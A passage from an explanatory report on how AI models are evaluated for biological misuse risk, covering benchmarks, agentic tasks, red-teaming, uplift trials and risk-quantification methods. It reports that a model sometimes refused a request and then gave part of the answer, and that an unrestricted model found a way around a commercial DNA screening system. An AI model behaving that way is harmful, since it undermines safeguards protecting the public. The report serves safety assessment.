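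The usual remedy is a harder test, such as SecureBio's World-Class Bio, which has 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists possess. Models write their own answers, and graders check them against a list of points that must be present or absent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, though the two models scored almost the same on the virology test.

Testers also have to keep the answers from leaking. A few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two public tests posted in full online. Biosecurity questions could themselves inform an attacker, which is another reason some companies keep theirs secret. Pannu and colleagues suggest a private system for developers to share such tests with one another and with governments.

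The main weakness of question sets is that they measure knowledge, while an attacker would need to carry out the work. They also make the model's task easier than it would be in practice, because an expert has written each question in the right technical language and included the relevant details. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter or be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

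### Design tasks for AI agents

An agentic test gives the model tools, such as a programming environment and biological databases, and a task to complete. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes one called ABC-Bench, which has three tasks: designing pieces of viral DNA that would fit together, finding weaknesses in the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot.

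SecureBio compared the models with biologists who had doctorates, at least a year of molecular biology experience and two years of coding experience. Every model beat the median biologist on every task. Claude Opus 4.6 designed the DNA pieces perfectly in every run, and two other models wrote the robot code perfectly in every run, so those two tasks are close to saturated.

Models did worse on the screening task, for which no published instructions exist. SecureBio concluded that they were better at applying established methods than at inventing new ones. This was less true a few months later, in June 2026, when a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safety training set a new record on the task by reliably finding a way around one commercial screening system. However, the method was already known, and SecureBio thought it would be inconvenient in practice.

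The comparison with biologists probably overstates how capable the models are. All three tasks require programming, where the biologists most often fell behind. SecureBio also suspects that some of the biologists were not very motivated, whereas a real attacker would be.

SecureBio also checked whether one of the results held outside a computer. In June 2025 an assistant gave an OpenAI model the instructions for a standard kit, the positions of the materials and photographs of a robot. The model wrote code to assemble DNA, and the assistant passed back any error messages until the code ran. All three attempts produced the correct DNA. Three attempts at one routine procedure are not much evidence, but few agentic test results have been checked outside a computer at all.

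Some newer tests examine whether a general-purpose model can operate biological AI models. SecureBio's ABLE tests an agent on each stage of designing a protein with specialised tools. GPT-5.6 Sol has the best results so far on every stage it attempted, but it refused the high-level planning. Another SecureBio test requires an agent to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper describing it. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's versions achieved 82% of the originals' performance. If agents can do this reliably, withholding a model's weights while publishing a detailed paper may offer less protection than it seems to.

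RAND, an American research institute, has also tested whether AI agents can choose and use biological tools. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) called for targeted testing of what agents can design.

Agentic tests are more realistic than exams because the model has to produce something that works, at least when checked by computer. But each test covers only a few steps of a long process. ABC-Bench leaves out most of what someone would need to obtain and use a pathogen, and SecureBio warns against treating its results as proof that AI has made biological weapons easier to develop.

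### Probing by experts

In expert red-teaming, specialists talk to a model at length to find out what help it could give someone with bad intentions. Unlike a fixed test, this lets them follow up on surprising answers.

For the April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5, three SecureBio scientists with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours testing two unreleased versions. They found that the model discussed concepts but usually withheld practical details. They thought this would limit how much the model could help a novice, but that an experienced scientist could still benefit from its advice on which direction to take and which problems to expect.

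In one of their exercises, a scientist described a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed experiments that largely matched a real but unpublished study. The model is therefore unlikely to have simply reproduced the study from its training data. A multiple-choice exam could not have tested this kind of planning.

The scientists also noticed that the model sometimes refused a request but then gave part of the answer. SecureBio saw the same thing in its agentic tests. Counting only refusals would have made the model look safer than it was.

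The weakness of red-teaming is that the result depends on the experts. Three other scientists might have asked different questions and reached a different conclusion, and there was no control group to show what the experts could have achieved without the model. GPT-5.5 also refused so often in two of the three experts' specialities that it was hard to judge its knowledge of them. Two months later, SecureBio's staff tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals and concluded that it could give experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, although it still needed human judgement.

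This is most of the public evidence on how much AI models help experts, the subject of developers' higher thresholds. The controlled trials have mainly tested novices.

### An uplift study on computers

In the uplift study by Zhang and colleagues, the comparison group could search the internet but not use AI. The other participants could also switch between several mid-2025 models and check one model's answers against another's.

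In the study, ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without the models. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did longer design and coding tasks, each working only with the models or only without them. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

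The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The models raised novices' accuracy a little more than threefold, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices' average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' average. Novices with models also beat experts on two of the other three tests that had expert scores.

Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, a long virology exercise, the group without models did slightly better, by a margin small enough to be chance. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for this exercise, so there was less for a model to find. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

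On most tests, the best model working alone did better than novices using models. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. The novices may have done worse because they didn't know when to trust the model. A model's exam score can therefore be a poor guide to how much it will help a novice, and the same models could have provided more uplift to people who were better at using them.

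The study's main limitation is that all its tasks ended with an answer on a screen. A model can supply such an answer directly, so the study measured something close to the models' greatest strength. The group that answered the written questions was also very small, and participants knew whether they had access to a model, which may have affected how hard they tried.

### A trial in a real laboratory

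*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial that tested how beginners perform hands-on laboratory work. The nonprofit research group Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of experience with the relevant laboratory methods. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

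For eight weeks the participants worked alone in four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions. The goals were to measure liquids accurately, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. Together these tasks model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers kept the tasks separate and used only harmless materials, so nobody learned to make anything dangerous. An institutional review board at the company Advarra approved the trial.

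The trial was unusually careful. The researchers registered their main question in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Part of the funding came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers of the tested models. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board and commented on the trial's design, but had no authority over it.

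The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

These numbers are too small to rule out a substantial effect. With five successes in the internet group, the group with models would have needed at least 13 to pass the trial's test of statistical significance. Twelve would have failed the test, despite being more than double the internet group's rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with models making novices anywhere from about a quarter as likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

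The researchers also calculated how likely their trial was to detect effects of different sizes. If models doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If models tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance was 73%.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them. Outside forecasters, who included subject experts and people with strong forecasting records, also expected too much, predicting 12% and 27%. The trial showed that the work is harder for beginners than almost anyone had thought, with or without AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that after forecasters saw the results, their estimates of the wider biological risk moved closer together.

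The other measures suggest a modest benefit. Among people with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. By pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

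The conversations between participants and models help explain why the benefit wasn't larger. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A video can show a beginner what healthy cells look like, or how to keep a sample clean, in a way that text cannot.

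Some of these problems may already be much smaller. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, which are more than a year old. Those models made mistakes when designing DNA that fits together, but by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a similar task perfectly on ABC-Bench. Better models would not necessarily improve a beginner's manual skills, however. The result shows what novices could do with mid-2025 models. It is a poor basis for confidence about current models, because nobody has published a trial of this size with those of late 2026.

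The trial also differed from real life, which made the task easier in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy materials or combine the steps into one process, but they couldn't ask a friend for help, study at home or keep trying for a year. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who worked on the trial, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

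Such trials are also too slow for a developer that releases a new model every few months. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the results appeared the following February. The GovAI post suggests running trials about every six months to check whether the faster tests still predict what people can do. It adds that the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run them well, rather than of money, and that trials of how much models help experts will be much harder to design.

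### Getting a model to show what it can do

All of these methods can underestimate what a model can do. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can by giving it better instructions, suitable tools and enough computing time. A tester who does this badly will record a low score and may conclude that the model is safe. A more patient attacker could then get better performance from it than the tester did.

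*BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of tools by giving the same model the same biology and chemistry questions twice. The model answered 74.6% correctly on its own and 78.5% when it could search the web and work through a problem in stages. With these tools, it correctly answered nearly half of the questions it had previously got wrong, so it must also have got many wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Testing only one setup would therefore have missed some of the model's abilities.

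Computing time matters because current models can reason at length before they answer. A tester who limits that time to save money may get a worse answer than an ordinary user would. SecureBio used a very high reasoning setting when it gave GPT-5.5 its question sets. But more reasoning doesn't always help. In Provatas and colleagues' test, the model did best when it took few or a moderate number of steps, perhaps because the questions that needed many steps were harder.

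Refusals can distort a score even more. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens. Counting each refusal as a wrong answer would make it seem to know almost nothing about the subject. It outscored GPT-5.5 on the few questions it did answer, but that comparison is also flawed, because the questions a model agrees to answer may be easier than the rest.

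The best way to measure a model's biological capabilities is to test a version without trained refusals, which usually only the developer can provide. On the DNA screening task, the version of GPT-5.6 Sol intended for release refused to take part, while the version without refusals set the record. The refusal provides evidence about the safeguard but not about the model's underlying ability. Both results are useful, but the second matters more if someone finds a way around the safeguards or steals the weights.

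People also differ in their skill at elicitation. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture, although the models could interpret images and the participants had all received four hours of training.

### Tests for biological AI models

Most of these methods don't work on a model that reads and writes protein or genome sequences, because it can't answer exam questions or hold a conversation with an expert. A tester has to give it a computational task, such as predicting whether a mutation will stop a protein from working, and compare the output with known results. The biosecurity evaluation of the genome model Evo 2, for instance, reused ProteinGym, a public set of such tasks that researchers had created to measure how well models work.

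Pannu and colleagues propose that testers derive a capability of concern from each category of dangerous research in dual-use policy. For example, if the policy covers experiments that make a virus better at evading immunity, the matching capability is designing such a virus. When they published their list in 2025, this was the only example capability that had been both achieved and confirmed by experiments. Others were in development.

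Pannu and colleagues advise against building tests around a list of dangerous pathogens, partly because biologists increasingly move parts of one organism into another. A general capability, such as predicting what makes a virus spread more easily, would matter whichever virus someone applied it to. They leave the hard part, turning such a broad description into a test with a score, to governments and developers.

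Nobody can be sure a biological design works until someone builds it, but building a dangerous design to test a model would create the risk that the test is supposed to prevent. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which test a similar ability on something harmless.

The experiment with bacteriophages from Evo's models shows what a proxy can reveal, although it wasn't a safety test. Aharony (2026) reports in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* that the researchers built 285 of the designs and 16 worked. This is good evidence that a model can write the genome of a working virus, but much weaker evidence about viruses that infect people, which the developers had left out of the training data. Aharony lists how far such abilities carry over from one group of organisms to another among the most important open questions.

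Another safe method is to test a model's predictions against past mutations. Aharony cites a model that learned only from sequences collected before 2020 and then predicted 66% of the common mutations that later appeared in an important part of the COVID-19 virus. These mutations had already occurred during the pandemic, so nobody had to create them for the test. But this kind of test covers only changes that have already occurred naturally, not worse ones that a model might design.

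NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) found that large biological models were still poor at predicting the effects of viral mutations and at handling cases unlike their training data. Smaller tools built for one purpose often did better. Testers therefore can't assume that the biggest biological models are the most dangerous, though that assumption roughly holds for chatbots.

Elicitation is also harder when the weights are public. For instance, a test of the original Evo model would have missed any abilities it gained when other scientists trained it further on human viruses. A thorough tester would have to try similar training, which takes time and may produce a dangerous model.

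More than a thousand biological models exist, so testers also need to decide which ones to test first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) focuses on tools that materially help to design or engineer biological agents or to plan experiments, and gives less attention to tools that only classify or interpret data.

The most systematic attempt to rank AI-enabled biological tools is the Global Risk Index, which RAND created with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. According to Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, the index rates tools on how useful their capabilities would be for misuse, how mature they are and how easily people can get them. These criteria are sensible, since a powerful tool that only its developers can run may be less worrying than a weaker one that anyone can download.

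The index leaves out the names of the tools it examined in detail. Publishing a ranked list of the most dangerous ones could help an attacker choose. But without the names, other researchers can't check the ratings, and developers may not learn that their tool scored badly. RAND is now building a follow-up, the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Aharony notes that the Observatory relies on reviews of published literature, which can only be as informative as the tests that developers chose to run and report.

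## What standard methods turn evidence into a risk judgement?

Test results cover only part of what an assessor needs to know. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) examined what AI-enabled biological tools could do, but noted that its analysis was not a formal risk assessment, which would also have to consider intent and other factors.

Biologists already have standard procedures for assessing the risks of laboratory work. Adapting them to AI models has proved difficult.

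### How laboratories assess risk

The main international standard is ISO 35001, *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations* (2019), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A laboratory that follows it identifies the hazards and threats in its work, assesses the risks, reduces them and checks whether its precautions work. ISO defines a biorisk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, where biological material is the source of the harm.

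The World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* and CDC's *Biological Risk Assessment* describe much the same cycle. GAO found that US health agencies take similar steps when they review pathogen research. They assess the dangers of the pathogen and the experiment, then decide whether the proposed precautions are adequate.

Suppose a technician has to spin tubes of infected blood in a centrifuge. The hazard is the bacterium in the blood, and a tube could crack and spray droplets into the air. The laboratory judges how likely a crack is and how ill the technician could become. It might call the event unlikely but the consequences serious, and decide to use a sealed lid that staff open only inside a safety cabinet. It then assesses the remaining risk, called the residual risk, and managers decide whether they can accept it. A CDC guide advises laboratories to consider what could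 go wrong at every step of a procedure and to judge each risk by the same criteria so that they can compare the risks.

Laboratories usually express these judgements in words or rough scores, so two laboratories can follow every step of the standard and still disagree about what counts as "unlikely". At a National Academies meeting on gain-of-function research, one speaker asked whether the safety records of high-containment laboratories were good enough to calculate the risk of an accident.

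ISO 35001 also covers deliberate harm. A threat here is a person or group with the motive, means and opportunity to cause such harm. But the standard deals with the theft, misuse or release of biological material and applies only to organisations that handle it, so it does not cover a company that trains a genome model but has no laboratory. In January 2026 ISO published a much longer guide, *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations* (2026), but according to the British standards body BSI, the guide adds no new requirements.

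The same vocabulary can apply to AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats a model with dangerous capabilities as the hazard and the release of a biological agent as the event. Applying it is difficult because many things have to happen between the hazard and the event, mostly in places the developer never sees.

### Methods for judging misuse

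Some methods deal specifically with research that others could misuse. In *Dual-Use Quickscan*, Vennis, Schaap and colleagues (2021) describe a free online questionnaire they developed at the Netherlands Biosecurity Office. A researcher answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to 15 questions about the biological agent, the knowledge and technology involved, and the possible consequences of misuse for the environment, the economy and society.

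The more often the researcher answers "yes", the more likely the work is to have dual-use potential. After even one "yes" or "unknown", the researcher should talk to a biorisk adviser, such as the institution's biosafety officer. The two can then assess the risk in more detail and write a plan to reduce it. If they are still in doubt, a committee can take over. If every answer is "no", dual-use potential is unlikely, but Vennis and colleagues do not rule it out. They recommend repeating the questionnaire during a project because unexpected results can change the answers.

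The Quickscan, which the Dutch public health institute RIVM still offers, is quick and gets researchers to discuss their work with someone else. But it does not measure how serious a risk is. A "yes" about a pandemic virus counts the same as a "yes" about a microbe that could damage electronics. The researcher answers alone and the website does not store the answers, so nobody else would know if they ignored a worrying result.

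Some American proposals aim for more precision. The Institute for Progress' *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023) recommended that NIH develop a tool like the Quickscan and set numerical limits where possible. It cited an existing rule that defines virulent Newcastle disease virus, which infects poultry, partly by a score of 0.7 or more on a standard test in chicks. For experiments with no such test, it suggested that NIH hire forecasters to estimate the probability of a dangerous result.

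The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 made this problem more pressing because it does not quantify a "substantial" risk. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), published six weeks later, urges agencies to decide transparently, using objective criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research. RAND intends the criteria to help both human experts and AI systems review proposals.

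Objective criteria could make universities' decisions more consistent but not necessarily right, because reviewers can consistently apply a badly chosen criterion. RAND's framework also starts from the government's definition, which concerns research with a biological agent. It could therefore help a reviewer judge an experiment that uses a design produced by an AI model, but assessing the model itself is a different task.

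### A virus-design model under NTI's guidance

NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* is for funders deciding which research to support. Its three steps are rapid screening, detailed assessment and risk mitigation. Suppose a university group asks a charity for money to train a model that designs virus shells for delivering gene therapies. The group will work entirely on computers and plans to publish the model's weights.

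The first question in the rapid screening is whether the research is entirely in silico. The research in question is, but NTI says its advice on such work is still under development and that funders should use other guidelines for now. The guidance also excludes AI-enabled biological design that could lead to physical products, for which NTI plans a separate framework.

A funder could still try the questions for laboratory research to see how far they help. A project goes on to detailed assessment if it involves a pathogen that could cause an epidemic, changes that could make an agent more harmful on a large scale, or an agent whose risk is unknown. The university group does not plan any such work, but someone who downloads its model might do it, so a cautious funder would go on to the detailed assessment.

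NTI asks one set of questions about the size of the possible harm and another about its probability. The table compares how a funder could answer some of these questions for an ordinary laboratory experiment and for the published model.

| What the funder needs to know | Laboratory experiment | Published virus-design model |
|---|---|---|
| Could the work make a virus more transmissible or resistant to vaccines? | Reviewers can examine the planned changes | Partly: testers can measure related abilities, but users decide what to design |
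| How safe is the laboratory, and how experienced are its safety staff? | The funder can check | Unknown, because anyone could use the model anywhere |
| Does the institution have a good safety record? | The funder can check | The funder can check the developer's record, but not the users' |
| Could a safer approach bring similar benefits? | Reviewers can compare methods | Reviewers can consider a narrower model or restricted access |
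| Can the researchers stop if they discover a serious danger? | Yes | Only before they publish the weights |

The questions about probability are the hardest to answer about the model because they assume that a known team will do known work in a known building. Once the weights are public, the group cannot find out who is using them or recall the copies. Users can also train the model on new data, so someone may misuse a version that the funder never assessed.

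The benefits are uncertain for the same reason. NTI says that research which could cause widespread harm should go ahead only if the applicants can show that:

- they will work safely, securely and responsibly;
- they have minimised the residual risk;
- the research should bring substantial public health benefits in the near term, with a plausible plan to share them fairly;
- no safer research could achieve the same ends.

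The university group could describe the gene therapies it hopes for, but other people would have to develop them. Benefits are difficult to judge even for laboratory work. *A simple benefit assessment framework to support decisions on human pathogen research* (2024) proposes a method that rates research as less beneficial if the pathogen is unlikely to evolve naturally. A funder could apply that reasoning more easily to a single experiment than to a model with thousands of possible uses.

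The third step is to reduce the risk. Much of the advice concerns laboratory facilities and biosafety officers, but some applies to a model. For example, NTI recommends a plan for handling sensitive information before publication, and the group could use one to decide whether to publish the model's weights.

If the group kept the weights and offered the model as a service to vetted scientists, it could ask users where they work and what they plan to make, and close the account of anyone who misused the model. Many of the questions that had no answer for the published model would then have one. But the service would cost money to run, and vetting would exclude some scientists with good reasons to use the model. NTI's questions can therefore help a funder choose between ways of releasing a model, even though NTI did not write them for that purpose.

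### Putting a number on the risk

Another approach is to estimate how much harm a model would add, on average, each year. A simple version of the calculation is:

*added expected harm per year = attempts per year × increase in the probability of success × harm per successful attack*

The following figures are invented. Suppose two groups a year try to start an epidemic, and an AI model raises each group's chance of success by 0.001, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, the model adds 2 × 0.001 × 100,000 = 200 expected deaths a year.

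The table shows what happens to the answer if one of the invented inputs changes.

| Invented scenario | Attempts per year | Increase in probability of success | Deaths per successful attack | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 200 |
| Model helps much less | 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 2 |
| Model helps much more | 2 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
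| Attack causes a much worse epidemic | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |

An expert could defend any of these rows, because there have been too few biological attacks to show which is right. Changing the second input alone raises the estimate from 2 deaths a year to 2,000. A regulator that allowed no more than 50 expected deaths a year would approve the model at the first estimate and reject it at the second.

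The average can also mislead, because the deaths would not be spread evenly across years. Under the starting assumptions, 200 expected deaths a year means an extra chance of roughly 1 in 500 each year that 100,000 people will die, and in most years nobody will. *Dark Speculation* (2025) suggests using a method from insurance, the compound Poisson process, in which both the number of disasters and the size of each loss vary at random. This produces a range of possible losses, so decision-makers can see how bad the worst years might be.

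The simple formula assumes that a model changes only the chance of success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version that subtracts the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with it. Suppose the invented model also leads two more groups to try. The expected harm with the model is 4 × 0.002 × 100,000 = 800 deaths a year, and without it 2 × 0.001 × 100,000 = 200. The model therefore adds an expected 600 deaths a year, three times the first estimate.

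Anterola and colleagues also account for how the developer releases the model, by multiplying the harm by a number for how exposed the model is. The number is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's service and less than 1 for restricted access. It can be more than 1 for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards and retrain the model. The 200 deaths in the first example would fall to 20 if vetting users cut the multiplier to 0.1, and rise to 600 if publishing the weights raised it to 3. Both multipliers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for biology.

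### Breaking an attack into stages

A biological attack's chance of success is easier to think about in parts. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. If an attacker has to complete every stage, the overall chance of success is found by multiplying together the chances of completing each one.

In a simpler, invented example, an attacker has a 50% chance of completing the planning stage, a 1% chance of completing production and a 10% chance of completing release. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000. A chatbot that made planning certain to succeed would raise this only to 1 in 1,000. A tool that increased the chance of completing production from 1% to 10% would raise it to 1 in 200.

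A model can therefore do extremely well on knowledge tests and still add little risk if the practical stages remain very hard. Anterola and colleagues warn that this may change, because biological design tools and automated laboratories are starting to make those stages easier. They also point out that most existing tests cover the stages where information matters most. The later stages have the greatest potential consequences, but there are no agreed tests of AI for them.

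Multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage can also make the risk look too small if the assessor considers only one way to complete a stage. If two independent methods each have a 10% chance of working, an attacker who can try both has a 19% chance of completing the stage.

### Where would the numbers come from?

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for making such estimates:

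1. Choose a set of scenarios.
2. Break each one into factors, such as the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they do.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts how much a given score would change each factor.
6. Combine their estimates in a computer simulation, which repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and produces a range of results.

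The fifth step, which incorporates a test score into a risk estimate, depends on expert judgement because no experiment has established how scores relate to an attacker's chance of success. An expert might have to estimate how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with a model that scores 54% on a virology test than with one that scores 44%.

Anterola and colleagues tried a similar approach on cyberattacks and biological attacks in July 2026. For cyberattacks, they could start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculated that the most advanced models would add about $68 billion if the public could use them. Many of their inputs were their own assumptions, but the result was so far above the $1 billion they used for comparison that large errors would not have changed their conclusion about public access.

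For biology, they described how to calculate the chance of success but did not estimate the number of attempts or the harm per attack. They concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical threshold. The contrast is unsurprising, since the FBI received 859,532 complaints about internet crime in 2024 alone, while biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to count.

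Risks without precedent are even harder to estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that the method can break down when AI creates a new target, because the number of attempts without AI is then zero, and multiplying zero cannot give the added risk. Entirely new forms of attack cause a related difficulty. This matters for biology because one of the main worries is that experts could use AI to make something that has never existed.

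When numbers are unavailable, an assessor can use words with agreed meanings. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) assesses how wars between smaller powers could affect the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. It uses a scale from British intelligence in which phrases such as "realistic possibility" stand for ranges of probability. Such phrases avoid false precision, but they do little to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, a difference that often matters most.

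Developers have mostly avoided probabilities too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% on a criterion requiring it to state acceptable risk as a probability and a severity. The framework described the capabilities that would cause concern, such as helping a non-expert make a pandemic agent, but not what probability of disaster the developer would consider unacceptable.

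Even a rough calculation can be useful if the assessor publishes the inputs. People who disagree about a release can then see whether they differ on the number of attackers, the help the model provides or the size of an epidemic, and look for evidence on that point. A final figure without its assumptions would hide where they disagree and make the assessment look more certain than it is.

### Attempts at a standard for general-purpose models

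The most developed standard for biological tests of general-purpose models covers how developers report the tests. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, and wrote a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, along with a three-page template.

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scored 54% on a virology test and is therefore safe to release. To meet the STREAM standard, the developer would have to provide much more:

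- **Relevance:** what threat the test relates to, and what score would establish or rule out a dangerous capability.
- **Test design:** how many questions there were, what kind they were and how the answers were marked.
- **Model and methods:** which version the testers used, which safeguards were on and how they tried to get the best performance.
- **Results:** how much the score varied between runs, and how people performed on a comparable test.
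- **Interpretation:** what conclusion the developer drew, what evidence would have changed it and whether anyone notably disagreed.

The developer should also state how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, because a company that finishes its tests the day before a launch has little time to act on them. If publishing part of the report could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the sensitive details to an independent body and including a statement from that body in the report.

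Such details can change what a score means. OpenAI, for example, altered a published test of laboratory protocols so that its o3 model had to write answers instead of choosing from a list. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who did not know about the change could be misled by comparing the score with earlier ones. Medicine has long had a similar checklist for clinical trials, CONSORT.

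STREAM assesses the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test or of the conclusion about risk. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this important limit. A developer could receive full marks for describing a poor test perfectly. The first version also concentrates on question sets and similar tests, and gives only preliminary guidance on trials that measure how much a model helps people.

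Industry guidance also deals mainly with testing. McCaslin and colleagues refer readers to a 2024 list of evaluation methods from the Frontier Model Forum. Such a list can help a developer choose a test, but someone still has to decide what the result implies about risk.

European law has made this gap more important. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to model and estimate the risks from their most advanced systems using "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on them either. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 specialists.

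The best-known example of estimating the risk of rare disasters comes from the nuclear industry. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues explain that this is harder for AI because a general-purpose model has an enormous number of uses and operates in settings its developer did not choose, whereas engineers can list most of the ways a pump or valve might fail.

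One leading proposal is to build scenarios and estimate the harm from each, as Anterola and colleagues do. Another is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. If a tester found that a model was better than expected at giving laboratory advice, they could update that part of the network, and the change would carry through to the overall estimate. But large networks need many probabilities, and experts find it hard to supply reliable ones.

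Jackson and colleagues think progress will require independent evaluation, different levels of disclosure for different audiences, and institutions that keep the risk models up to date. In the meantime, a company can follow the Code with a method it chooses itself. Two companies could therefore assess similar models, reach opposite conclusions and both say they used the state of the art.

### Attempts at a standard for biological AI models

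Methods for assessing biological AI models are at an earlier stage. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on them through its US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), one reply, from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), said that methods for assessing such models were "not yet well-established".

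EBRC said that biological models take in and produce different kinds of data, so a test for a protein model may be useless for a genome model. It also warned that two models may each seem safe alone but be dangerous when someone uses them together, and that test results do not reliably predict what will work in a laboratory. EBRC suggested first defining which capabilities would be dangerous and then designing tests around them, within a common framework that testers could adapt to each type of model.

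*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of the most advanced biological design tools, including non-commercial ones. These evaluations would cover the academic models that the main AI laws leave out.

Some researchers have started to build scoring systems. In February 2026, RAND published one for AI tools that could help modify viruses. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026), the system separately scores how severe a change would be and how much skill someone would need to make it. It covers five functions of viruses, including which hosts they infect and how they spread. Assessors can use it to consider both highly dangerous changes that only experts could make and milder ones that AI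 has enabled many more people to make. RAND proposed basing regulatory limits and federal funding conditions on the scores.

The Global Risk Index sorts tools into broader groups. It rated 13 of the 57 tools it examined red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for case-by-case review. These colours help officials decide what to examine first, but they don't measure the probability of an attack.

RAND is also developing a calculator for the people who build such tools. A developer will enter a model's features and release plans, and receive a risk estimate and suggested safeguards. This could help an academic group with no biosecurity expertise. RAND stresses that the result will not be a safety certificate, and a developer who wants a reassuring answer could enter information that makes the model look safer than it is.

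In 2026, Provatas and colleagues reviewed other attempts at a standard method and found them fragmented. One framework organises test questions by type of threat and by the attacker's abilities. Another adapts traditional laboratory risk assessment to AI in synthetic biology. Provatas and colleagues also proposed their own system, which is useful but adds to the number of separate frameworks.

### Is the science strong enough to support a mandate?

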